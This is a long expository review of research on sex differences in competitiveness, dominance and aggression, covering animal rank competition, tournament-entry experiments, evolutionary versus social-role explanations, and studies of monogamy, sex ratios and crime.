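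Fighting for rank can be less attractive to females than to males, even when rank is equally valuable to both, because females may gain its benefits more slowly. Suppose high rank brings a male eight extra young in one season and a female one extra young every two years for sixteen years. Both gain eight, but the male gains all of his within weeks, so he loses little of this gain if an infected wound kills him the following winter. The female has to stay alive and healthy for sixteen years to gain as many. Even apart from the risk to dependent young that Campbell stressed, she should therefore prefer safer ways of gaining rank, even if she wants it just as much.

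Counting fights alone would miss much of the competition between females, because some of it involves very little aggression. According to *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success*, female chimpanzees at Gombe seem to queue for higher rank instead of competing for it every day, while males compete vigorously. Other forms of competition are violent but don't look like duels. Clutton-Brock and Huchard think infanticide by females is probably more common than by males. Female red-fronted lemurs drive other females out of the group, which makes the victims more likely to die.

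Some females keep competing when food is plentiful, which is evidence against a stronger reply, that females want rank only as a means of getting food or safety and should stop competing once they have enough. Dominant females in several species do suppress their subordinates less when food is abundant. But alliances of female yellow baboons attacked others most often when food was most plentiful, and dominant female geladas harass subordinates for no obvious gain. Stockley and Bro-Jørgensen suggest that such attacks can benefit the attacker later by reducing the number of young that will compete with her own descendants, so a female can gain from attacking others even when she has all the food she needs.

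Nobody has yet measured whether rank affects lifetime reproductive success more in males or in females. In 2013, Clutton-Brock and Huchard knew of no study of a social vertebrate that had directly compared the sexes. Males may well gain more from high rank in most polygynous species, and competition for mates is a good explanation for their larger bodies and more dangerous fights. But female hyenas, chimpanzees and meerkats provide strong evidence that selection can also favour dominance seeking because it brings food, helpers and safety for the young. Competition for mates therefore cannot be the only source of the drive for dominance, although it can make that drive stronger in males.

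## How large are the sex differences in competitiveness and dominance, and do they vary between cultures?

Economists compare men's and women's appetite for competition by giving people a task and letting them choose whether their pay will depend on their own score alone or on beating others. The standard version comes from Niederle and Vesterlund (2007), in *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?* Forty men and forty women in Pittsburgh, in groups of two men and two women, added up sets of five two-digit numbers for five minutes at a time. The experiment had four parts:

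1. Everyone earned 50 cents per correct answer, a piece rate.
2. Everyone competed in a tournament. The best of the four earned $2 per correct answer and the others earned nothing.
3. Each person chose the piece rate or the tournament and then did more sums. Those who chose the tournament had to beat the others' scores from part 2.
4. There were no more sums. Each person chose whether to keep the piece rate for part 1 or enter that old score in a tournament.

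Men and women were equally good at the task, and women won 11 of the 20 tournaments in part 2. But 73% of the men and 35% of the women chose to compete in part 3.

The winner earned four times the piece rate, so entering the tournament raised expected earnings for anyone with more than a 25% chance of winning, which meant people who could solve about 14 problems or more. Eight of the 12 women at that level chose the piece rate anyway, compared with 3 of the 12 men. Entering lowered expected earnings for people who solved 11 or fewer, because they had at most about a 6% chance of winning, yet 11 of the 18 men in this group entered, as did 5 of the 17 women.

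### Confidence, risk and the taste for competing

Part of the gap came from differences in confidence. Three-quarters of the men guessed that they had come first in their group in part 2, compared with 43% of the women. Among people with the same scores, women were 38 percentage points less likely than men to enter the tournament. When Niederle and Vesterlund also adjusted for guessed rank, the gap fell to 28 points.

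Niederle and Vesterlund used Part 4 to help account for attitudes to risk and to hearing how one ranks. Participants could choose a similar gamble, with the same news about rank, but did not have to perform against rivals afterwards. Adjusting for this choice as well reduced the gap to 16 points. Niederle and Vesterlund attributed the remaining gap to men's greater liking for competition itself.

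Other economists dispute that last step. A guess about rank is a crude measure of confidence, because a man who is 90% sure of winning and a woman who is 40% sure may both guess that they came first. The adjustment then treats them as equally confident. In 2019 Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv used more thorough measures of confidence and attitudes to risk, and the remaining gap disappeared. In 2022 Van Veldhuizen kept the odds and people's beliefs the same but removed competition from the choice, and the gap hardly changed. Lozano and Reuben reported in 2025 that most people consistently like or dislike competing, but men like it no more than women do.

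In *Gender differences in willingness to compete*, Buser (2026) reviews this debate and notes that women still rate themselves as less competitive on questionnaires. The difference is about as large as the sex difference in agreeableness. Men clearly enter tournaments more often, but it is less clear that they do so because they enjoy beating people. A man who enters because he overestimates his arithmetic may not particularly want to outrank anyone.

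The gap in Pittsburgh was also unusually large. Markowsky and Beblo (2022) combined 110 studies in *When do we observe a gender gap in competition entry?* and found an average gap of 13 percentage points, about a third of the Pittsburgh gap. In a representative Dutch sample, Buser, Niederle and Oosterbeek (2024) found that 34% of working-age men and 22% of working-age women chose to compete.

### Maasai and Khasi

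Most of the early volunteers were Western students, so the gap might have reflected how Western families raise children. Gneezy, Leonard and List (2009), in *Gender Differences In Competition*, tested this among the Maasai of Tanzania, who are patriarchal, and the Khasi of north-east India, who trace descent through mothers. Each person had ten chances to toss a tennis ball into a bucket three metres away. They chose to be paid either a fixed sum per success, or three times that sum if they outscored an unseen opponent and nothing otherwise.

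| | Men who competed | Women who competed |
|---|---|---|
| Maasai (40 men, 34 women) | 50% | 26% |
| Khasi (28 men, 52 women) | 39% | 54% |

The Khasi result, famous as a reversal of the usual pattern, comes from a small sample. The margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 23 points either way, so Khasi men and women may be equally competitive. The evidence that the sex gap differs between the Maasai and the Khasi is stronger. But the two societies differ in far more than their rules of descent, so comparing them can show that the gap is not universal without showing what removes it. *Equality of the Sexes and Gender Differences* also points out that matrilineal societies are not usually ruled by women.

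Andersen and colleagues (2013) made a closer comparison, between children in a matrilineal and a patriarchal society in India. Girls in the patriarchal society became less competitive around puberty, while boys and girls in the matrilineal society did not differ at any age. Puberty changes both hormones and parents' expectations of their daughters, but hormones alone cannot explain why only one group of girls changed. Lowes (2021) compared matrilineal and patrilineal groups from one region of Central Africa and found sex gaps in competitiveness of similar size in both, so tracing descent through mothers is evidently not enough to make women as competitive as men.

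### Three generations in Beijing

If two societies have differed for centuries, it may be impossible to find out why, but China changed within a few decades. Booth, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Compete*, studied people from Beijing and Taipei born in 1958, 1966 or 1977, about 100 from each birth year in each city. The oldest Beijing group went to school during the Cultural Revolution, when the Communist Party campaigned hard for equality between the sexes with slogans such as "women hold up half the sky." The youngest grew up entirely under the market reforms that followed. Taiwan had the same Confucian traditions and also grew richer, but it had no communist revolution.

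Booth and colleagues found that Beijing women born in 1958 were more inclined to compete than men of the same age, and more than younger Beijing women. In the two younger groups, women were either less inclined to compete than men or no different. In Taipei, they found no significant differences by age or sex, which makes it less likely that age alone explains the Beijing results. Each comparison involves only about 50 men and 50 women, and the Cultural Revolution disrupted childhoods in many ways besides promoting equality. Still, the result suggests that a single generation's upbringing can remove or reverse the sex gap in competitiveness.

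### Sixty-two countries

Much larger surveys can now show how unusual these cases are. In *A competitive world*, Buser, Cappelen and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 66,072 people in 62 countries with about 85% of the world's population. Respondents said how strongly they agreed that they were generally willing to compete against others. Because they had nothing at stake when they answered, the team checked the question on 1,002 Americans who also played for money. Of those who strongly agreed, 64% entered a tournament, compared with 24% of those who strongly disagreed.

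Worldwide, 51% of women agreed that they were willing to compete, about 12 points lower than the figure for men. More men than women agreed in every country except Bulgaria and China, where women led by 7 points. The largest gaps, of more than 30 points, were in the United States and Egypt, which treat women very differently.

Differences between countries were much larger than the average difference between the sexes. In Japan, 31% of people said they were willing to compete, compared with 84% in Ethiopia. Some of this variation may reflect how readily people in different cultures agree with survey statements. But people also tended to be more willing to compete where incomes were more unequal and populations were growing faster, as one would expect if they were responding to the stakes and the number of rivals.

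Researchers disagree about whether equality between the sexes narrows the gap. Studies of teenagers in up to 79 countries found that girls were further behind boys in more gender-equal countries. Buser and colleagues found larger gaps among adults in richer countries, but not clearly in more gender-equal ones. Within countries, the gap was smaller among people who had been teenagers when women had more political power. Comparing generations within a country is more informative because the country's lasting characteristics, including how people there tend to answer surveys, affect every generation. But other changes that came with women's political gains could still have caused the difference.

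### What changes the gap

In several experiments, the sex difference also depended on the task. It appeared when people did sums but not when they worked with words, which suggests that women avoid contests they think favour men. But other experiments found gaps of the same size in both kinds of task. In one of them, Swiss boys were more willing than girls to compete at a letters task, even though the students expected girls to do better at it.

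Apicella, Demiral and Mollerstrom found in 2017 that men were more willing than women to compete against others, but that the sexes were equally willing to compete against their own previous scores. This suggests that the difference isn't mainly due to women disliking uncertain pay, which would also make them avoid competing against themselves. A second team found the same pattern, but two others found that men were more willing to compete against themselves too, in one case when earnings were more volatile.

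Teams have a more consistent effect. When Healy and Pate let people compete in teams, the gap in entry shrank by two-thirds, because more women and fewer men entered. Dargnies found that strong male players stayed out because they feared having a weak teammate. The sex of the opponents can also matter. On a Dutch game show with prizes of hundreds of thousands of euros, women were much more likely than men to take a smaller sum and avoid the contest when most of their rivals were men, but not when most were women.

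Women are also more willing to compete when the prize goes to their children or when they can share it. This fits evidence that other female mammals often compete over what their young need. But Tungodden and Willen found that mothers were less likely than fathers to enter their child in a contest.

Losing may widen the gap over time. Buser and Yuan found that among people who chose to compete and lost, women were much more likely than men to stop competing. In the Dutch Mathematics Olympiad, narrowly missing the second round made girls less likely to take part again but had no effect on boys. Some studies of elections found that women were less likely than men to run again after a defeat, but one study of state and local elections in the United States found no difference. Anyone climbing a hierarchy will lose some contests, so a difference in persistence could matter more than a difference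 in first attempts.

### Competing, dominating and leading

Winning one of these tournaments does not give the winner power over anyone else. In Niederle and Vesterlund's design, a person's choice did not affect what the others earned. Psychologists have several measures that come closer to dominance, but their results do not all agree.

Competitiveness includes both the enjoyment of competing and the desire to win, which Buser and Oosterbeek measured separately. People with a strong desire to win tended to be more narcissistic and manipulative, while those who enjoyed competing tended to be outgoing and confident. Of the motives they measured, the sexes differed most in enjoyment, which has less to do with dominance. However, Buser also describes a survey measure of willingness to take part in "dirty" competition, in which people can sabotage a rival, lie about their own performance or retaliate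 against the winner. Women scored significantly lower on it, and people with high scores were more likely to be managers or supervisors.

Assertiveness means speaking up and taking charge, which a person can do without threatening anyone. Alan Feingold's 1994 meta-analysis of personality tests found that men scored about half a standard deviation higher than women on assertiveness. The difference has changed over time. Jean Twenge's 2001 analysis of American samples found that women's scores on assertiveness and dominance scales rose from 1931 to 1945, fell until the late 1960s and then rose again until 1993. Women's scores followed changes in their education and employment, while men's scores showed no such pattern.

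Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups in society to stand above others. Men score higher than women on average in most samples. But this is an attitude about groups, so a man can score high without wanting to lead his own group.

Whether psychologists find a sex difference in the desire for power over others depends on how they measure it. In four studies published in 2014, Schuh and colleagues asked people directly. Women consistently reported less desire for power than men, which partly explained why fewer of them held leading positions. An older method asks people to write stories about pictures and counts the themes of influence and control. David Winter reviewed that research in 1988 and found no sex difference in the average strength of the power motive. Women may want power as much as men but be less willing to say so, or the story method may measure something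 too vague to reveal a difference.

Researchers can also put strangers in a group without a leader and see who becomes one. Alice Eagly and Steven Karau (1991) combined such studies and found that men emerged as leaders more often (*d* = 0.32). The male advantage was larger when leadership meant getting the task done (*d* = 0.41), while women more often became the leader who kept relations in the group friendly (*d* = 0.18). Katie Badura and colleagues (2018) later combined 59 years of research and found that men's advantage had shrunk but not disappeared. Becoming a leader also depends on whom the others will follow, so these figures do not measure ambition alone.

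### How much the sexes overlap

If willingness to compete follows a bell curve with the same spread in each sex, and everyone above a certain point on it chooses to compete, we can convert the percentages from different studies into effect sizes. In the global survey, 51% of women and about 63% of men said they were willing to compete, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.3. This means that 38% of women are more competitive than the average man, compared with 50% if the sexes were the same.

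| Measure | Approximate *d* | Women above the average man |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament entry, Pittsburgh 2007 | 1.0 | 16% |
| Tournament entry, Dutch sample 2024 | 0.36 | 36% |
| Willingness to compete, 62 countries | 0.3 | 38% |
| Assertiveness, 1994 review | 0.5 | 31% |
| Leadership in groups, 1991 review | 0.32 | 37% |

With a *d* of 0.3, a randomly chosen woman is more competitive than a randomly chosen man about 42% of the time. As with violence, the sexes differ more at the extremes. Among people more than two standard deviations above the average woman in competitiveness, there are about two men for every woman. If the most powerful jobs were allocated only by whether people were that competitive, women would hold about a third of them. In the Dutch data, differences in competitiveness accounted for about 10% of the gap in how often men and women of similar education held high-level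 positions.

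## Do these differences come from evolved minds or from social roles?

Psychologists who agree that men are on average more violent and more willing to compete than women still disagree about why. Evolutionary psychologists such as David Buss, David Schmitt and Archer think selection shaped men's and women's motives as well as their bodies. Wendy Wood and Alice Eagly think selection mainly shaped bodies, and that the differences in behaviour come from the different work men and women do.

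### The two theories

In the evolutionary account, sexual selection made men more willing than women to take risks for status. If so, the differences should be widespread, appear early in life, respond to hormones and resemble those in related species. They should also be largest where the danger is greatest. Under this account, competition should also depend on local conditions. Campbell, for example, found more fighting among young women in places where drug habits had left few men who seemed suitable partners.

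Wood and Eagly (2012) give the fullest statement of the rival theory in *Biosocial Construction of Sex Differences and Similarities in Behavior*. They start from two differences: women bear and nurse children, and men are larger and stronger. These differences make some jobs easier for one sex, depending on the local economy, so men and women divide the work. People then see women looking after infants and men going to war, and conclude that women are by nature kind and men are by nature aggressive. These beliefs become gender roles, which are shared ideas of what men and women are like and how they should behave.

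Parents prepare children for these roles, and adults conform to them because others expect it and because they come to see themselves that way. Hormones also help people perform their roles. In this theory, a man's testosterone rises before a match because his role involves competing. The rise in actresses' testosterone when they played a boss is consistent with this explanation.

The theories overlap more than the dispute suggests. Both start from evolved physical differences between the sexes and accept that upbringing matters. *Ultimate and proximate influences on human sex differences* (Bailey, Oxford and Geary, 2009) points out that social learning and sexual selection are logically compatible. Selection may explain why a trait spread, while learning explains how a child acquires it. Archer replies that Wood and Eagly's theory is still a rival, because it explains how the sexes could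 behave differently without selection for different minds. But the 2012 version of their theory also says that upbringing interacts with sex differences in children's temperament, which narrows the disagreement.

| | Evolved motives | Social roles |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers | Boys may be more aggressive before they have learned much about gender | Differences depend on temperament and on how adults treat boys and girls |
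| High androgens before birth | Make girls behave more like boys | Matter mainly if they change how others see a girl or how she sees herself |
| Countries where the sexes have similar roles | Differences persist | Differences shrink |
| Other primates | Similar differences where males compete for mates | No particular resemblance, apart from effects of size and childbearing |

### Bodies and toddlers

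One argument for evolved motives starts from the sex difference in strength, which Wood and Eagly accept. In a commentary on Archer's article, Aaron Sell asked why selection would have made men larger and stronger if men and women had always fought equally often. It would be odd for selection to give men bodies suited to fighting without also making them readier to fight.

Eagly and Wood answer that the size difference between men and women is small for a primate, and that species with such small differences have many kinds of mating system. They also note that the difference narrowed during human evolution because females grew larger, so selection on females matters too. This weakens any inference from body size to intense competition for mates, and the modest inequality in men's reproduction is also evidence against such competition. But their argument doesn't explain why men have such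 strong upper bodies, which Archer attributes to fighting.

Archer's best evidence comes from very young children. In four observational studies of children aged about two to four, boys were more physically aggressive than girls by 0.66 to 1.42 standard deviations. These studies were small, with 30 to 66 children each, and the largest difference was for grabbing another child's toy. But another study followed children over time and found a sex difference in mothers' reports at 17 months, which was no larger at 29 months. Because physical aggression peaks between ages two and three and then declines, Archer infers that children mostly learn to restrain their aggression rather than learn to be aggressive.

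Archer claimed that Eagly and Wood had predicted the gap would grow steadily through childhood, but they replied that they never had. Boys are encouraged to be aggressive in sport and punished for it in class, so the theory implies no simple trend. This is a fair reply, but they still can't explain a difference at 17 months unless adults already treat boys and girls very differently or the children differ in temperament.

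Behme (2009), in *Does sexual selection explain why human aggression peaks in early childhood?*, suggested that the same evidence could mean selection had favoured the ability to curb aggression. From early in life, girls are better than boys at suppressing immediate impulses, so the sexes might differ more in restraint than in the urge to attack. That difference could still have evolved, but it would be weak evidence that boys have a stronger drive to dominate.

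The sex difference in self-reported physical aggression does not grow at puberty. It is 0.56 standard deviations at ages 6 to 11 and 0.46 at ages 12 to 17. If hormones cause the early difference, they probably do so before or soon after birth.

### Androgens before birth

Congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH) is a genetic condition in which the adrenal glands make too much androgen, starting in the womb. Most genetic females with CAH are raised as girls and take medicine that lowers their androgens after birth. Researchers can therefore compare them with their unaffected sisters to see how high androgens before birth affect a child whom others treat as a girl.

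On average, girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH) play more with toy vehicles and other toys that boys tend to prefer. In 2007 Vickie Pasterski and colleagues reported that girls with CAH were also more active and aggressive than their unaffected sisters. Many of these girls are born with partly masculine genitals, so their parents might expect them to be boyish and treat them that way. But in an earlier study, Pasterski's team watched families at play and found that parents encouraged daughters with CAH to use girls' toys more than they encouraged their unaffected daughters. The illness and its treatment could also affect behaviour, and most studies are small because the condition is rare.

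These studies provide little evidence about dominance. A girl can enjoy toy trucks and wrestling without wanting to be in charge, and a measure of aggression may not distinguish a child who hits others to control them from one who loses her temper. A better test would be to follow girls with CAH and their sisters into adulthood and compare how often they seek authority over others.

Experiments on monkeys avoid the influence of parents' beliefs about gender. Young male rhesus macaques wrestle and chase each other more than young females do, much as boys play-fight more than girls. Robert Goy and colleagues gave testosterone to pregnant macaques and found that their daughters played more roughly than other females. In 1988 they reported that treatment late in pregnancy had this effect even though the daughters' genitals looked female. The rougher play therefore can't be explained just by other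 monkeys responding to infants that looked male.

This is strong evidence that hormones before birth can affect play in a related species. But Archer left play-fighting out of his figures for children because it has different motives from aggression. Play-fighting is also a poor guide to wanting rank, since female macaques play less roughly than males, yet adult females and their relatives fight to keep the rank they inherit from their mothers.

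### Thirty-seven cultures and the equality paradox

In 1989 Buss reported that, across 37 cultures, women cared more than men about a mate's earning prospects, while men cared more about youth and looks. Men may therefore have evolved to seek wealth and rank partly to attract women, even without a rival to fight.

Eagly and Wood reanalysed the data in 1999, comparing countries on a United Nations index of women's earnings, share of professional and managerial jobs, and seats in parliament. In more equal countries, men and women differed less in how much they valued a mate's earnings or domestic skills. That makes sense if women look for a rich husband mainly where they have little chance of earning much themselves. The sex difference in the importance of looks did not shrink in the same way.

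Steven Gangestad and colleagues found in 2006 that the link with equality disappeared after they adjusted for income, latitude and region. Eagly and Wood objected that these adjustments removed part of the effect of equality, because wealthier countries tend to be more equal. Adjusting for income makes sense if wealth both makes countries more equal and changes what people want in a mate, but not if equality changes preferences by making women richer. Thirty-seven cultures are too few to tell which is true.

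Later attempts to repeat the result have counted against Eagly and Wood. *The origins of sex differences in human behavior*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues as a failed replication. In 2020 Kathryn Walter and colleagues surveyed 14,399 people in 45 countries. They found Buss's sex differences again, but the only robust link with equality was that couples were closer in age in more equal countries.

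Sex differences in personality often run opposite to what role theory predicts. Richard Lippa found that the sexes differed less in agreeableness, a trait that tends to be low in aggressive people, where gender roles were more traditional. Schmitt and colleagues found larger differences in several personality traits in more equal and prosperous countries. Researchers call this the gender-equality paradox. A common evolutionary explanation is that people with more freedom can follow their own inclinations. But sexual selection theory does not require this, and evolutionary psychologists could also have explained smaller differences as an effect of changed conditions.

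The paradox may also come partly from how people answer questionnaires. Suppose that, on an objective scale of aggressiveness, the average man scores 6 and the average woman 4 in two countries. In the first, men and women mix freely and compare themselves with everyone, so the average man calls himself aggressive and the average woman calls herself gentle. In the second, they live and work apart and compare themselves only with their own sex, so both call themselves average. A survey would show a sex difference only in the first country, although the real difference is the same in both. Eagly and Wood therefore prefer measures of what people do.

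### What expectations can change

Among such measures, violence between partners supports role theory most clearly. Surveys ask people how often they have slapped, kicked or otherwise attacked a partner. In the United States, men and women report about the same number of attacks, but women are more likely to be injured. In samples from four non-Western countries, men attacked their partners more than women did (*d* = 0.15 to 0.30). Across 16 countries, attacks were less male-biased where women had more power, with a correlation of −0.79. Archer accepts that social roles help to explain this variation.

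Women's local power also seems to matter. In a study of 90 societies, wives were less likely to be victims of marital violence, and husbands more likely, where women worked in groups. Such groups give women money and support, so a wife may be more able to leave or hit back. This suggests that fear of the consequences, as well as beliefs about how women should behave, limits women's aggression.

In 1994, Jenifer Lightdale and Deborah Prentice tested how social expectations affect aggression, using a video game in which players dropped bombs on an opponent. Men were much more aggressive than women when players were identifiable (*d* = 0.92), but women were more aggressive than men when players were anonymous (*d* = −0.41). Role theorists concluded that anonymity let women feel free to ignore what others expected of them. Archer argued that it also removed the risk of retaliation, which women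 may have evolved to fear more than men do. Eagly and Wood rejected this reading. An experiment could separate the two explanations by hiding players' identities while letting the opponent retaliate.

Women have also fought in wars when their societies needed or wanted them to. The West African kingdom of Dahomey trained all-female units in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, after warfare had left it short of men, and banned these soldiers from having sex. Eritrean women fought beside men in the war of independence from Ethiopia, where the fighters organised communal childcare. These cases are good evidence that women can fight effectively when pregnancy and childcare don't prevent them, but they can't show whether the average woman would be as keen to fight as the average man.

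### Women and the plough

If physical differences lead to a division of labour and then to beliefs about men and women, old farming methods might still affect those beliefs. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup argued that the plough had affected them in this way. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than digging with a hoe, and a mother cannot easily look after a child while controlling an ox. So in societies that used the plough, men did more of the work in the fields, and people came to believe that women belonged at home.

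Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested this idea by estimating how much of each country's population descended from plough users. They adjusted for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies. Compared with a country where nobody had such ancestors, one where everybody did would have:

- 12 percentage points fewer women in the labour force
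- 15 points fewer firms with a female owner
- 5 points fewer women in parliament

Societies that already favoured men might have been quicker to adopt the plough. Alesina and colleagues therefore applied the same method as Dube and Harish did for queens, with crops in place of first-born children. Wheat, barley and rye benefit more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, so the team used the land's suitability for each group of crops to predict which societies had used the plough. The resulting estimate for women's employment was even larger, at about 22 points.

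That estimate is doubtful because the crops, or the places suited to them, probably affected women's work in ways other than through ploughing. In the same study, suitability for sorghum and millet had no clear effect on whether people ploughed, yet it was associated with a share of women in the labour force about 19 percentage points higher.

Data on the children of immigrants are better evidence that beliefs play a part, because these children grow up with the same laws and job market as their neighbours. Among daughters of immigrants to the United States, those whose fathers came from plough-using societies were about 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. A married woman was also less likely to work if her husband's parents came from a plough-using society.

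Recent studies mostly support the link between ploughing and gender roles across countries. *The effect of plough agriculture on gender roles* (Baiardi and Naghi, 2024) used machine learning to allow for more complicated relationships and found an even larger effect. *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality* (Vu, 2025) found that a history of ploughing did not predict how many men worked, as one would expect if the plough affected gender roles rather than employment in general. It also found that folktales in countries with a history of ploughing more often portrayed men as violent and active and women as dependent and domestic. But its results for immigrants' children became much less certain when it controlled for how stable their ancestors' climate had been.

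The plough study is good evidence for the part of Wood and Eagly's theory that says physical sex differences shape the work men and women do, and that this work shapes beliefs about them. It is much weaker evidence about motives, because a woman who stays at home may want power as much as one who runs a company. The study's most relevant survey question asked whether men make better political leaders. People in districts with a history of ploughing agreed more than people in other districts of the same country, but that belief could keep women out of office however ambitious they were.

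### Which traits have the best evidence?

The case for evolved motives is strongest for physical aggression between people of the same sex. The sex difference appears in toddlers, androgens before birth probably contribute to it, and men commit most same-sex killings wherever researchers have looked. Most published commentators on Archer's article preferred sexual selection to role theory. But roles seem to explain much of the variation in violence between partners, so one group went too far in calling role theory a "vestigial remnant of human exceptionalism."

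The evidence on competitiveness is mixed. The sex gap appears in nearly every country, which fits an evolved tendency, and an evolved difference in attitudes to risk could contribute to it. But the results from Beijing women who grew up during the Cultural Revolution suggest that upbringing can outweigh any such tendency.

The evidence is weakest for the desire for power. Psychologists' measures give conflicting results on whether men want it more, and toddlers' fights and congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH) provide little evidence about it. In Twenge's analysis of assertiveness, a related trait, men scored 0.40 standard deviations higher than women in 1968, but women scored 0.07 higher than men in 1993. Genes cannot have changed much in 25 years. Feingold's much larger estimate from 1994 suggests that the gap may not have vanished, but social roles explain the changes over time more easily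 than evolved motives do.

### Evolved does not mean fixed

An evolved trait can depend heavily on circumstances. Human skin evolved to form calluses where something rubs it repeatedly, so a farm worker has them and an office worker may have none. Men's readiness to fight may be similar. Where no court or police force will protect a herder's animals, ignoring a challenge encourages other thieves, so a reputation for revenge is useful. He can walk away from an insult with little risk if the law protects him. In Japan, killings by young men fell considerably after 1955 as the country grew richer and more young people went to college.

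A difference with a social origin can still be hard to change. If Alesina and colleagues are right, beliefs that began with plough farming have lasted for centuries and survived emigration to countries where hardly anyone farms.

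## Does monogamous marriage reduce competition among men?

If men's readiness to fight depends on their circumstances, a society might reduce it by changing the rules of marriage. Under normative monogamy, law or custom allows each person, however rich or powerful, only one spouse at a time. Rich and powerful men lose most from this rule, yet they usually have the most say in making laws. In *The puzzle of monogamous marriage*, Henrich, Boyd and Richerson (2012) tried to explain why normative monogamy spread anyway, reaching Japan in 1880, China in 1953 and India in 1955.

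Henrich and colleagues argue that limiting men to one wife lets more poor men marry. In their account, a poor man with a family has more to lose, so he takes fewer risks and commits fewer crimes. A rich man who can't add wives invests in his children and his business instead. Trade and savings grow, and societies with the rule outcompete those without it, or the others copy them. Henrich and colleagues call this process cultural group selection.

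They limit the claim to complex societies with trade and standing armies. They think a large pool of unmarried young men could be an advantage where groups prosper by raiding their neighbours, and that polygyny might spread there instead.

### Eight men without wives

Henrich and colleagues imagine a society of 20 men and 20 women. The 12 highest-ranking men marry one woman each. The top five then take a second wife, the top two a third, and the top man a fourth. All 20 women are now married (12 + 5 + 2 + 1), so the other eight men, 40% of the total, have nobody to marry, even though most husbands (seven of 12) have only one wife.

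This is more polygyny than many societies have. A quarter of the men in the example have several wives at once. Among the Savanna Pumé, South American hunter-gatherers, only 11% of men do so at any point in their lives, according to *Are We Monogamous?*

Henrich and colleagues argue that monogamy makes men's reproduction more equal, citing a study of Mormons in the nineteenth century, when the United States government was suppressing polygyny. The opportunity for sexual selection was 2.4 times as great in men as in women in 1830, but only 1.17 times as great by late in the century. They acknowledge that much else changed in those years. Ross and colleagues found no measurable difference in men's reproductive skew under compulsory monogamy.

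The evidence that monogamy makes men invest more in their children is also weak. In 90 Mormon households, poor men had 6.9 children per wife who survived to age 15, while rich men had 5.5. Even rich men with only one or two wives had 5.7, which Henrich and colleagues attribute to these men spending resources on seeking more wives. But the figures don't show what share of children survived, so the rich men's wives may have borne fewer children rather than lost more of them.

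### Does marriage keep men out of trouble?

Married men commit fewer crimes than single men, but that could be because women avoid marrying criminals. Sampson, Laub and Wimer (2006), in *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?*, therefore compared each man's offending when he was married with his offending when he was not. They followed 475 high-risk boys from Boston, born between 1924 and 1932, to age 32, and 52 of them to age 70. The men were about 35% less likely to commit a crime when they were married.

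This method rules out lasting differences between men, such as a violent childhood, but not changes within a man's life. He may find a wife only after he has stopped drinking and got a job. A later review with the same title, *Does marriage reduce crime?*, covered 58 studies. Most found less crime after marriage, but none had fully ruled out this kind of selection. In some of the few that checked the timing, men gave up crime before they married.

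In *Family Formation and Crime*, Massenkoff and Rose (2024) linked records of arrests, births and marriages in Washington State, which let them follow the timing closely. Arrests of men fell by about half over the three years before the wedding and then stayed flat. Having a serious girlfriend might have caused some of the fall, but marriage itself apparently did little to reduce arrests further.

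Fatherhood had a clearer effect. First-time fathers' arrests for property crimes, drugs and drunk driving fell by about 20%. Most of the drop came six or seven months before the birth, when many men would have just learned of the pregnancy. Massenkoff and Rose found a similar difference when they compared these men with fathers of stillborn children. But fathers' arrests for domestic violence rose by 50 to 100% around the birth.

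Unmarried parents accounted for almost all of the lasting fall in crime. This supports the idea that men take fewer risks once they have a family, and the fall in their testosterone might also support this. But it means a rule about marriage would reduce crime mainly by helping more men become fathers, or become fathers sooner.

### Surplus men in China and the United States

China provides a test of what happens when some men cannot find wives. After the one-child policy began in 1979, many parents used sex-selective abortion to ensure they had a son. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of men per woman aged 16 to 25 rose from 1.02 to 1.06, while arrests almost doubled. In *Sex Ratios and Crime*, Edlund, Li and colleagues (2013) compared provinces year by year and estimated that a 1% rise in this ratio increased crime by 3.4%.

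Men commit most crimes, so having more of them would increase crime even if nobody behaved differently. But a 1% rise in the ratio of men to women raises men's share of the population by at most 0.5%, so the extra men alone could raise crime by only 0.5%. The rest of the increase suggests that the average man committed more crime. Men married at about 25 on average, so most men in this age group would have been single anyway. Edlund and colleagues think the men faced stiffer competition for wives, which made them willing to take more risks for money.

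In the model, men compete harder as women become scarcer, but only up to about 1.6 men per woman. Beyond that ratio, men begin to compete less because their chance of marrying is so low.

The sex ratio depends mostly on births about two decades earlier, so a crime wave could not have caused it. But the estimate is fragile, because once Edlund and colleagues adjusted for economic conditions and other changes over time, they found the effect only if they also allowed each province its own long-term trend. Even if the estimate is correct, surplus men explain only about a seventh of the rise in crime, by the team's calculation.

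Results from other studies conflict on whether places with more men are more violent. Schacht, Rauch and Borgerhoff Mulder (2014), in *Too many men*, reviewed 20 such studies. Nine found more violence where men were more numerous, nine found less, and two found mixed results or no link. Four of the nine that found more violence measured attacks on women, such as killings by partners and forced sex. When women are scarce, men may use violence to keep a partner rather than to defeat rivals.

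Schacht, Tharp and Smith (2016), in *Marriage Markets and Male Mating Effort*, examined 3,082 American counties and found that homicide, assault, rape, other sex offences and prostitution were all less common where there were more men per woman, after adjusting for poverty, ethnicity and region. They explain this by supply and demand. When women are scarce, a man has to offer commitment to get a partner and has good reason to keep her, but when women are plentiful, he can pursue several and may fight other men who do the same.

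This explanation could be right, but the county data can't establish it. Killings and prison sentences remove men, so violence may cause a shortage of men as well as result from one. The Chinese study better separates cause from effect, while the American one shows that an excess of men does not necessarily bring violence. Both studies were done in monogamous countries, so neither directly tests the effects of polygyny.

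### Polygyny and war

Henrich and colleagues compared countries by how common polygyny was. Widespread polygyny was associated with a pool of unmarried men 13 to 27% larger than where polygyny was almost absent, and countries with more unmarried men had more murder, rape and theft. They cautioned against putting too much confidence in these results, partly because their measure of polygyny was crude. Their count of unmarried men included all those aged 15 and over. Polygynous countries tend to have high birth rates, so a larger share of their men are teenagers, who are usually single under any marriage system. The adjustments they list include income, inequality and democracy, but not age.

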